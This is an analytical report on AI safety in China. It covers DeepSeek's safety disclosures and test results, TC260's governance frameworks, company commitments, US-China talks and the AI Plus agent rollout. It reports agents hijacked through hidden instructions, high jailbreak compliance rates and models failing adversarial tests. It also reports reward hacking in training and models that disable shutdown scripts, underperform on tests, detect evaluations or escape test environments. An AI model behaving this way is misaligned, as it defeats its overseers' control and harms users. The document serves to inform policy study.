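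DeepSeek disclosed much more when *Nature* published a revised version of the paper on 17 September 2025, after review by eight outside experts. Reviewers had pointed out that the manuscript contained almost nothing on safety tests, and DeepSeek added a long section on them. It had tested R1 on public safety benchmarks and on its own questions about discrimination, crime, other harmful behavior and ethics. It had also tested R1 in many languages and against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. DeepSeek rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024. Jailbreaks made every tested model less safe, and R1 was among the most vulnerable.

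DeepSeek rated R1 much higher for safety when it ran behind the company's "risk control system". This system searches conversations for listed keywords and sends suspicious conversations to another DeepSeek model, which decides whether to block them. DeepSeek advised other companies using R1 to build something similar, but it can't force them to. It also acknowledged that R1's reasoning could make a dangerous plan more practical, and that people could remove the model's safeguards by training it further.

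This was unusually candid, and it happened because a journal's reviewers asked for it. Chinese regulators don't require companies to publish this kind of information. The new section still dealt mostly with harmful answers. It didn't measure how much R1 could help a skilled attacker, or what the model would do if given tools and left to work alone. The *South China Morning Post* reported that month, citing one unnamed person, that DeepSeek had privately tested its models for such dangers, including the ability to copy themselves. DeepSeek published no results at the time, although in December 2024 it and 16 other Chinese companies had signed voluntary safety commitments organized by China's AI Industry Alliance.

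### CAISI's evaluation of September 2025

Thirteen days after the *Nature* paper, the US government published its own tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The DeepSeek models were R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1. The American ones were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

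An attacker can hijack an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or an email account, by hiding instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of DeepSeek's three models, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

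A ratio of 12 could mean 12% against 1%, or 60% against 5%, and a company deciding whether to use the model would want to know which. NIST's summary does give the rates for jailbreaks. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The Chinese content test requires politically acceptable answers, so this is a different sort of failure from an agent obeying a stranger's hidden instructions, which no Chinese rule requires.

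The comparison may be unfair to DeepSeek. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the weights on its own machines instead of using the developers' services. It could do this only for DeepSeek's three models and gpt-oss, because OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published the weights of the other American models. CAISI must have tested those through the companies' services, with any filters built into them, while the DeepSeek models had none. A comparison with gpt-oss alone would be fairer, but NIST's summary gives only the combined American result.

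CAISI tested DeepSeek's weights without the company's risk control system, but many businesses run them that way on their own machines, so the results apply to them. The evaluation is also consistent with DeepSeek's own assessment. DeepSeek said R1 was about as safe as an American model from May 2024 and easy to jailbreak without outside filters, while CAISI compared it with American models from 2025.

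The administration was much less careful in how it presented the evaluation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it showed "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. His department also runs the chip controls, and President Trump's AI plan had directed CAISI to test Chinese models and look for vulnerabilities. This political involvement is a good reason to want others to repeat the tests, but it doesn't justify assuming that CAISI invented the results.

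### V4 and its safeguards

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, and CAISI published its evaluation of the model on 1 May. The evaluation covered capability and cost but gave no results for hijacking or jailbreaks, so it can't show whether DeepSeek had fixed the weaknesses CAISI found in 2025.

CAISI put V4 Pro, the larger version, about eight months behind the American frontier. It estimated one ability score for each model from 16 benchmarks, a method psychologists use to compare students who have taken different exams. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* depends on the gap between the model's ability and the task's difficulty:

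- p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

Here θ is ability, δ is difficulty, and σ is a curve that turns the gap between them into a probability. CAISI then rescaled the abilities so that every 200 additional points triple a model's odds of success. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are 3^(460 ÷ 200), or about 12.5, times V4's. On a task that V4 has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

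Most of the difference came from a few tests.

| Test | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting software, unpublished) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32%, partly estimated | 46% | 71% |

V4 nearly matched the American models on well-known public tests, but not on CAISI's unpublished programming test or its hacking challenges. The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), features other tests on which V4 looks roughly level with leading American models. CAISI chose its tests in advance, which makes its lower estimate more believable. In 2025 CAISI had said that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American ones, but it found V4 cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.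 CAISI would probably have left out this result if it only wanted to embarrass DeepSeek.

The lag makes a failure of V4's safeguards less worrying, because anyone who gets past them has a model less capable at hacking than GPT-5.5. But V4 performs about as well as GPT-5, the best American model of August 2025, and DeepSeek can't recall the published weights.

In May, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), outside researchers from the safety group FAR.AI, found in *Security Stress Test* that V4 Pro refused every directly harmful request, including those about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, but that its safeguards failed in 98% to 100% of adversarial tests. They used DeepSeek's official API, so the results aren't open to the usual objection that testers had removed the company's filters by running the weights themselves. Either DeepSeek doesn't apply its risk control system to the API,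 or the system didn't stop these attacks.

One weakness they found was already publicly known from the previous model, V3.2. DeepSeek could have tested V4 against jailbreaks already in circulation, even if it couldn't anticipate every new one. The weakness's recurrence in V4 is the strongest evidence that the problem is a lack of effort. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reported in June that the firm Neo Research had also broken V4 Pro's safeguards with a three-year-old method.

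The 2025 and 2026 figures, 94% and 98%, come from different testers using different prompts, so they don't show that V4 is worse than R1-0528, but they do show that V4's resistance to deliberate attack was still very poor. V4 does well at refusing direct requests, which is what the Chinese content test measures. Some other Chinese developers may do better against attackers. CAISI found Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, potentially more robust to hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated.

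Neo Research found that Chinese models can recognize when someone is testing them and change their behavior. American models do this too. This behavior would make any safety test less reliable, including the one a company must carry out before launching a chatbot in China.

DeepSeek updated V4 quickly over the following months. Global Times' *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* describes the October update, V4.1-Flash-1017, as faster, cheaper and better on benchmarks. Each update changes the weights, so newer versions may score higher or lower than the May results. DeepSeek now serves V4.1 Flash on Huawei chips, whereas CAISI ran V4 Pro on Nvidia chips.

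### The American ban and Beijing's answer

On 19 October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security made public a late-July order removing DeepSeek from the computer systems of civilian federal agencies. The order also covers other companies' products developed with DeepSeek's models. One of the main concerns behind it is that DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the authorities could access American data, according to CNA's *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*.

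That worry applies to DeepSeek's app but much less to its weights. A contractor that runs V4 on a server in Virginia sends no data to Hangzhou, yet the order also bans the contractor's product. Hijacking would be a better reason to ban that product, because an agent that follows hidden instructions is dangerous wherever it runs.

China's foreign ministry accused Washington of overstretching the concept of national security, and the commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and said it ignored what Xi and Trump had agreed. The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026) adds that the commerce ministry wanted the two countries to use their AI dialogue instead. In these press accounts, the ministries question Washington's motives but do not dispute the test results. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecommunications analyst quoted by Global Times, argued that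 the ban would raise costs for American agencies. He also argued, probably correctly, that it would do little to stop the spread of models that anyone can download.

DeepSeek did not immediately respond to CNA's request for comment. It could give a more useful reply than either ministry by publishing its own hijacking results for V4, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. It has already shown in *Nature* that it can do this kind of work.

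### Stopping agents from cheating in training

DeepSeek has been more forthcoming about reward hacking, in which a model earns its training score without doing the task. For example, a developer might train an agent to repair software by rewarding it whenever the software passes a set of tests. The agent might repair the software, but it might instead delete the tests, or write code that detects them and prints the expected answers. If the scoring program can't distinguish these outcomes, it rewards them all equally.

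R1's training method shows how quickly a cheat can spread. For each question the model produced 16 answers. The training program scored them and compared each score with the group's average:

- advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a hard programming task. Fifteen are honest but fail, scoring 0, and one cheats and scores 1. The average is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.242, so the cheat gets an advantage of 0.9375 ÷ 0.242 ≈ 3.9, while each honest attempt gets about −0.26. The program then adjusts the weights to make the cheat more likely. Honest successes are rarer on harder tasks, so a single successful cheat gets a larger advantage.

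DeepSeek's first R1 paper warned that a large model can learn to fool another neural network that grades it. For mathematics and programming, DeepSeek therefore used fixed rules, such as checking a final answer or running the code. No such rules exist for questions about helpfulness, so it had to use a grading model. In the *Nature* version, DeepSeek reported that training for too long against this grader led to reward hacking, in which the scores kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. It therefore used the grader for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of training.

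Reward hacking is harder to prevent in agents, because they take many actions and can often change the system that scores them. DeepSeek has kept working on the problem, and the October 2026 issue of Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* covered how it mitigates reward hacking by agents. Safety researchers care about this partly because a model that learns to cheat its tests could also learn to deceive the people supervising it.

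DeepSeek also has a commercial reason to work on reward hacking, because customers won't pay for a programming agent that deletes the tests. Resistance to jailbreaks has less commercial appeal, since it mostly protects people who aren't DeepSeek's customers, and the training for it can make a model refuse honest questions. This may explain why DeepSeek has worked carefully on reward hacking but left a publicly known weakness to jailbreaks in place.

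### Did DeepSeek train on American models?

American companies complain that DeepSeek learned from their models without permission. Training one model to imitate a strong model's answers, called distillation, is a normal technique. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them from its own R1 model, to train smaller versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competitors, and neither offers its service in China.

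OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. In February 2026 it told a congressional committee that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions.

That month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed just over 150,000 of these to DeepSeek. Anthropic said DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind answers, grade answers, and find inoffensive ways to answer politically sensitive questions. The grading would let DeepSeek use Claude's judgement as a training reward. Anthropic said it had identified the accounts through shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and had traced some to particular researchers.

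DeepSeek accounted for under 1% of the exchanges, but that could still be a useful amount. R1's main fine-tuning stage used only about 800,000 examples, so 150,000 good ones would be nearly a fifth as many. The exchanges couldn't have supplied much of the model's general knowledge, which comes from pre-training. Anthropic didn't publish the account records, so outsiders can't check its attribution. The company also sells a competing product and presented the findings as an argument for the chip controls.

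DeepSeek had given a partial answer in the *Nature* paper. It said that the web pages used to train V3's base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. It said it hadn't deliberately added such data in the last stage of pre-training, and it told the reviewers that R1 had not learned to reason by copying OpenAI's models. Neither statement covers Anthropic's later allegations. Beijing has dismissed the American claims about distillation, CNA reported. In a separate dispute over stolen trade secrets in October 2026, the commerce ministry credited the rise of Chinese AI firms to long-term investment, self-reliance and open cooperation. If Anthropic is right, China's models also depended on foreign technology taken without consent, which the download figures don't show.

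Anthropic also argues that distilled models are dangerous because they copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. This is partly true. A filter that monitors Claude's users is separate from Claude, so copying Claude's answers won't reproduce it. A developer that collects only answers about mathematics and programming will collect few refusals. Further training can also weaken a model's existing refusals, even when the new examples are harmless. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) demonstrated this on Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

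A developer can copy refusals as easily as anything else, by asking the stronger model harmful questions and training on its replies. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude to make political answers safer for a Chinese audience, so the method can pass on caution when the developer wants it to. V4 Pro refused every direct request in FAR.AI's tests, so DeepSeek evidently gave it some safeguards, wherever they came from. But V4 lacks resistance to people who try hard to get past them. Developers usually build this resistance by attacking their own model and training it on the failures, which DeepSeek's staff could do without Claude.

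## National safety frameworks and the companies' voluntary commitments

No Chinese rule requires DeepSeek to test its models by attacking them before release. The closest official guidance is the voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of risks and suggested remedies that TC260, the committee behind the content test, has issued every September since 2024. It covers risks that the content test omits, such as help with weapons and AI systems that escape human control. Some companies have also made safety commitments at an international summit in Seoul and through a Chinese industry alliance.

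### Three editions in three years

TC260 writes the framework under the CAC's guidance. It wrote the third edition, released on 14 September 2026, with two institutes tied to the regulator and with other research bodies and companies, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on the website of the state news agency Xinhua. Some of the companies expected to follow the framework's advice therefore helped write it. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary in OhmyNews, puts the number of contributing organizations at 26.

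The entry on loss of control has changed the most. In *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), TC260 wrote that nobody could rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control. China Media Project (2024) highlighted the passage at the time. In 2025, TC260 added that a sudden, unexpected leap in a machine's intelligence might come first, and it adopted "preventing loss of control" as a governing principle. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes both changes.

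TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, models that deliberately did worse once they recognized a test, and models that broke out of an isolated test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 names no company, but the last description fits the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In the preface, TC260 also warns about AI that improves itself in ever faster cycles, perhaps beyond what people can foresee or control.

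TC260's first framework, published in 2024, was already fairly strong on biological and chemical weapons. In it, TC260 warned that AI could let non-experts design and make such weapons, and advised developers to keep sensitive material on them out of the training data. Concordia AI judged in *AI Safety in China #17* that this edition covered frontier risks substantially. The 2025 edition added that extremists and terrorists might exploit a model's knowledge, especially if the model can look up further documents. According to OhmyNews, the 2026 list includes all the catastrophic risks in the American debate. Concordia AI reported that September that the CAC had flagged the combination of AI and biology, along with loss of control.

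TC260 now gives cyberattacks their own category. It notes that an attacker can direct a complicated attack in ordinary language, and that defences built on fixed rules may stop working. It adds that an agent with a legitimate task may attack a computer system without being told to. It also worries that uneven AI progress is upsetting the balance of cyber power. The day before the release, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could threaten the country's critical infrastructure, so the official concern about dangerous AI is partly about American models.

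The committee is more even-handed about open-weight models. In 2024 it was mainly concerned that flaws in a base model would pass to the products built on it. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that the second edition showed growing concern about the abuse of open models but proposed only a weak countermeasure. In 2026 TC260 says that people can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that its developer can't repair every copy. In the same paragraph, it also complains that closed models have opaque rules, resist outside audits and leave users unable to adjust them. China's best models are mostly open, so a standards committee there was unlikely to conclude that publishing weights is a mistake.

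TC260 also counts American export controls as a risk. Its list of "inherent" risks includes hallucination, poisoned training data and the danger that certain countries will cut off chips, software and tools. The first edition made the same complaint, which remains even though the content test's clause on chip supply is gone.

### A yardstick without penalties

The 2025 edition introduced principles for grading risks, as SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains. The current version has five grades, based on where people use a system, how capable it is and how many people use it, and companies should match their precautions to the grade. This works well enough for a bank that installs a chatbot but badly for a company that publishes a model's weights, because that company can't know where or how many people will use the model.

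Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that the framework isn't compulsory but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they examine a company (杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). That gives the framework some force, much as the filing system gives force to the recommended content standard.

Three days after the framework's release, 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quoted Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, which helped draft the framework. He said that China still lacked regular professional testing for polluted training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of a model's guardrails. In the same report, Li Yangchun, of the other institute tied to the regulator, described an evaluation system that combines companies' own assessments, outside verification and spot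 checks by officials. Perhaps that system exists but still lacks the tests Wang described.

New legislation could make some of the advice compulsory but has been slow to arrive. The revised Cybersecurity Law mentions AI but creates no new binding duties for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. The national legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but hasn't published an official draft (Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*). Scholars led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have proposed a dedicated regulator and licences for high-risk AI. The one compulsory safety standard that officials are known to be drafting covers AI agents.

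### Xi's speech, and what "control" means

In July 2026 Xi Jinping attended WAIC for the first time and said that China must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", in the translation used by MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). He asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and said that AI should always remain under human control.

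Two months later TC260 put this list into the framework's fifth principle, in the same order and nearly the same words. When Xi mentions a subject, a standards committee has permission to work on it and lower-level officials have a reason to fund it. But a mention doesn't specify what they should build, and Chinese officials use "control" in several ways.

Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, understands the word as most AI safety researchers would. In a commentary on the CAC's website, reported by China Daily, he called the 2025 edition's emphasis on keeping technology under human control a "major leap". He said the aim was to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. Another expert commentary on the site referred to AI "breaking loose".

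Officials also use "loss of control" for more ordinary failures that don't threaten human survival. Guidelines on AI agents from May 2026 list "operational loss of control" beside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities. This would include an agent deleting the wrong files.

Control can also mean control by the state. Officials have long wanted technology in general to be "safe, reliable, and controllable". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* treats this slogan as a possible sign of concern about runaway AI, but it could equally be habit, since the State Council used nearly the same phrase in 2017. In the Five-Year Plan, "controllable" hardware means hardware that foreigners can't switch off. TC260's 2025 heading on weapons refers to losing control of knowledge, meaning that the wrong people might obtain it. OhmyNews concludes that Americans fear technology escaping human control,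 while Chinese officials fear it escaping the order of state and society.

Keeping the state in control requires filing rules, content filters and domestic chips, most of which officials already have, whereas keeping humans in control of a very capable model requires testing whether it deceives its examiners or resists being switched off, preferably while it is still in the laboratory. Xi's wording fits both meanings, but TC260's fits the second better. A committee interested only in political content would have no reason to list models that hide their abilities from testers, so at least some of the drafters mean what safety researchers mean by control.

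### A network, a working group and a laboratory

Britain and the United States each have a government body that tests advanced models, sometimes before release if the developer agrees. China's stated counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which leading Chinese institutions launched around the Paris AI summit of February 2025 (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*, 2025). It is a network of existing organizations, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai laboratory and CAICT. It isn't a government agency and has no regulatory powers.

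*How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces CnAISDA to a group of senior scientists and policy advisers who wanted China to have a voice in international discussions of frontier risk. CnAISDA's main job from the start was to represent China abroad, but it may be losing that role. In *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, Geopolitechs expected a new Chinese-backed world AI organization to take over. In 2026, TC260 named that organization, not CnAISDA, in its principle on international cooperation.

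TC260's new working group on AI safety is less visible abroad but may matter more, because the committee's drafts can become national standards. The committee has published a 90-page report on agents that identifies 11 threats. According to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, most are near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorized use of tools, and the report includes a few measures for intervening when an agent misbehaves.

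The Shanghai laboratory, a state-backed institute, does much of the technical work. It builds the Intern series of models and tests both these and other developers' models for dangerous abilities. Building models gives its staff skills that an agency that only inspected models would struggle to hire, but it also means that they test their competitors' models.

The laboratory has no known power to demand access to a model before release. It can download most leading Chinese models on the day they come out, which outside testers cannot do with closed American models, but by then everyone else can download them too.

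### Yellow lines and red lines

In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which comes closer than anything from TC260 to specifying when a developer should stop. It covers several large-scale dangers, including cyberattacks, biological threats, mass manipulation and loss of control. For each danger, it sets two thresholds that divide risk into three zones. The yellow line is an early warning, and the red line marks a level of risk that the framework defines as intolerable.

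| Zone | Position of the model | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below the yellow line | Deploy it normally and keep monitoring |
| Yellow | Past the yellow line but not the red one | Strengthen safeguards and limit deployment |
| Red | Past the red line | Suspend development, deployment or both |

Testers assess a model's risk by considering its deployment environment, the source of the threat and the capability that would make the harm possible. For example, if a new model began to beat trained virologists at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, that would be a warning about capability. Testers would then ask who might misuse the model and whether those people could use it without passing a filter or an identity check. A model with published weights would be much more worrying because people could run it without either safeguard.

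When the laboratory applied its own framework to leading models in 2025, it found none in the red zone, but it couldn't rule out that most had passed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

The framework has much in common with American laboratories' safety policies, including their main weakness: developers would assess themselves. It also fits open-weight models poorly, because most of the yellow-zone measures and all of the red-zone ones depend on the developer still being able to restrict or withdraw the model. Tests before release would need a wide safety margin, since others will keep improving a model after it is published. No Chinese authority requires such tests.

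### What the companies promised

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese one. The Chinese start-ups MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI did not sign.

The signatories promised to define the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, to explain how they would stay below it, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't stay below it. They also promised to publish a safety framework covering these points by the Paris summit of February 2025. METR, an American research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies at the end of 2025, and none was Chinese. As far as is publicly known, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI have still not published a framework.

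The Chinese pledge has a broader membership but weaker terms. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed safety commitments organized by the AI Industry Alliance, which CAICT helps run. They agreed to set up safety teams, test models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, be open about their models' abilities and limits, and support research on frontier safety. The alliance reissued the pledge at WAIC in July 2025 with more on frontier risks and international cooperation. Neither version sets a threshold at which a company must stop.

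That makes the commitment hard to break and almost as hard to verify. The companies were probably already meeting part of it when they signed, because Chinese law already required them to protect data and test what public chatbots will say. The record on the parts that go beyond the law is mixed. DeepSeek disclosed R1's weaknesses in *Nature*, but it released V4 with a publicly known weakness, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to test its own models by attacking them.

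More encouragingly, two companies have reportedly taken steps of the kind the pledge describes. In September 2026 Concordia AI reported that Zhipu had released GLM-5.3 in stages, which gives a developer a chance to see how people use a model before everyone has it. The next month it reported that ByteDance had a new safety department. The pledge may not have prompted either step, since a developer with foreign business customers might well do the same for commercial reasons.

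A company short of chips may also find voluntary commitments easier to drop than legal duties, especially commitments to run long biological or loss-of-control evaluations that nobody will ask to see.

### The talks with Washington

The American and Chinese governments held their first official AI talks in May 2024 and then none for two years. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume them, and Concordia AI noted the American treasury secretary's estimate that talks could begin within four to eight weeks. In early September, Xiao's *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026) still described them as forthcoming. The latest publicly reported meeting was between the two leaders later that month. Reuters reported that on 25 September the American side announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing calls the AI dialogue, with another exchange due by November. In Axios' *Trump's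 China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026), an analyst said China had used the earlier talks mainly to gather information, often sending diplomats with no technical training. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* argues that the leaders will have created "a channel rather than a process" unless both governments have agencies that can evaluate models and follow through.

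### Is the concern real?

Part of the case that Beijing is serious about AI safety is the seniority of the officials who speak about it. In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, one of China's seven top leaders, told the Davos forum that a driver can't accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration of China, urged particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. A Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had escaped a British test environment the month before, so the warning applied to Chinese models as well as American ones. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, says Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks but rank them differently.

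MIRI, an American research institute that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, has collected many such statements in a memo that presents them as evidence that Beijing is willing to cooperate. MIRI has an obvious interest in showing that China would join a halt. The quotations are still useful, especially as they come from more senior people each year, but a collection of encouraging remarks can't show how often the same officials talk about something else.

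Chinese policy bodies and experts often focus on matters other than severe AI risks. TC260 begins the principles of the 2026 framework by calling the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority". In late 2025, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*). Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* found Chinese experts and industry people mostly concerned with chip restrictions, filing requirements, content rules and copyright. In Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations rates China's willingness to make and keep robust international commitments as low.

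A guest on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* suggested that the leadership is considering AI safety but hasn't made up its mind. That fits the evidence better than either extreme. The think tank's ranking came before the break-outs of mid-2026, and TC260 revised its list within weeks of them. If officials were only performing concern for foreigners, they would have little reason to revise a technical document for Chinese companies, or to let one of their own say on state media that the testing isn't good enough.

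But writing down a risk takes little effort, and China has so far imposed duties mainly where the public can already see the harm, as with political content, AI companions for children and, soon, agents. The public would not see a loss of control inside a laboratory, or a model's help in making a pathogen, until something went wrong. Chinese officials are not publicly known to have held back any model because it failed a test for either risk.

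## Fast deployment: the AI Plus plan and the OpenClaw agents

While TC260 was writing about AI systems that escape human control, other parts of the Chinese government were trying to get AI agents into most of the economy. They were following AI Plus, a plan the State Council (2025) released on 26 August 2025. It calls for the "penetration rate" of agents and new smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and for China to become an "intelligent economy and smart society" by 2035. Within months, OpenClaw, an agent written by an Austrian programmer, was spreading through China. Some officials subsidized it, while others warned people about it.

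### The targets, and how officials respond to them

The plan covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The State Council lists dozens of uses, from breeding crops to helping doctors with diagnoses, but it doesn't specify what the 70% target is a percentage of. The plan's smart devices include phones, cars and home appliances, so China could get part of the way to the target as people replace their phones.

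Sheehan writes in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* that such targets are often too vague to measure. He describes a call and response in which the leadership announces a priority and local officials do something, almost anything, to advance it, because they can then expect better performance marks and faster promotion. AI Plus itself includes no criteria for grading these officials. Under the plan, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, coordinates the work, and each region is meant to adapt the plan to local conditions. Superiors still judge local leaders on jobs, growth, innovation and stability, and a new AI project can help with the first three immediately.

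Chongqing, a province-level city in the southwest, for example, responded with a plan in December 2025 that aims for more than 70% adoption by 2026, a year ahead of the national target, and more than 80% by 2027. The plan also lets state-owned firms count their AI research spending as profit when the city appraises them, so managers can spend on AI without appearing to perform worse. It includes test platforms and safety standards for models and agents, but gives no dates or numbers for them.

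The leadership has had second thoughts about this style of government. In February 2026 it began a five-month campaign to give local officials a "correct" understanding of performance. Analysts told Frank Chen of the *South China Morning Post* that the campaign might signal a move away from growth above all else. The campaign wasn't about AI, and local enthusiasm for AI remained high. People's Daily's *China's 31 Provinces to Advance Differentiated AI Development* (2026) counted more than 1,400 mentions of AI in the provinces' new five-year plans.

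Some outside analysts doubted that the targets were achievable. Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, pointed out that fitting AI to a hospital's procedures and legal duties takes months or years of paid work. Venture capital for that work was scarce, and local governments were short of money. People could install OpenClaw themselves, which avoided much of this problem but also meant that nobody had first adapted it to the job or checked what it could damage.

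### Why self-reliance needs users

In its AI Plus plan, the State Council promises to support Chinese AI chips and the software around them, and plans to use government purchasing to help the industry. It also wants better "fault tolerance" for people who try new applications, which presumably means that a failed experiment shouldn't end a career. Government purchasing and fault tolerance both bring Chinese chips and models the early users they need to improve.

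In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official lists "application as the driver" among the ideas behind the country's agent policy, meaning that use should lead to innovation, which should lead to more use. The AI Plus policy for manufacturing, *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre), calls for 1,000 model companies. It combines a "secure and reliable supply" of technology with wide use of three to five general-purpose models in factories.

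Agents are particularly useful for this policy because they use models heavily. A chatbot calls the model once to answer a question, while an agent sends a request, carries out the step the model returns, and sends back the result to get the next step, often dozens of times for one task. Each call is inference, which suits Chinese chips.

### What OpenClaw does, and who promoted it

OpenClaw is software that turns an AI model into an agent. Gordon (2026) explains in *'Raise a lobster'* that the user picks a model from any AI company. OpenClaw gives the model instructions for breaking a goal into smaller tasks, connections to email, calendars and other tools, and a memory of what the agent has done so far. Users can add "skills", small packages that give the agent more abilities. OpenClaw runs on the user's computer, and anyone can copy and change its code. Peter Steinberger released it in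 November 2025 and has since joined OpenAI.

OpenClaw's logo is a lobster, so Chinese users called running an OpenClaw agent "raising a lobster". On a Friday in March 2026, nearly 1,000 people, including students and retirees, queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have its engineers install the software. Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and JD.com also offered OpenClaw or products based on it, and the model developers MiniMax and Moonshot released MaxClaw and Kimi Claw. Freelance engineers charged 500 yuan (about 72 dollars) to install OpenClaw at a customer's home or office, and charged again to remove it if the customer got nervous.

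Cloud companies could earn money from the OpenClaw craze by renting out servers and charging for the tokens models processed. Global Voices' *China catches 'lobster fever' as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) quotes the blogger Yuan Guoxing as saying that a cheap Chinese model cost 30 to 80 yuan a month for light use, while a leading model such as OpenAI's could cost several hundred yuan a day. Most people who wanted an OpenClaw agent therefore had a strong reason to run it on a Chinese model.

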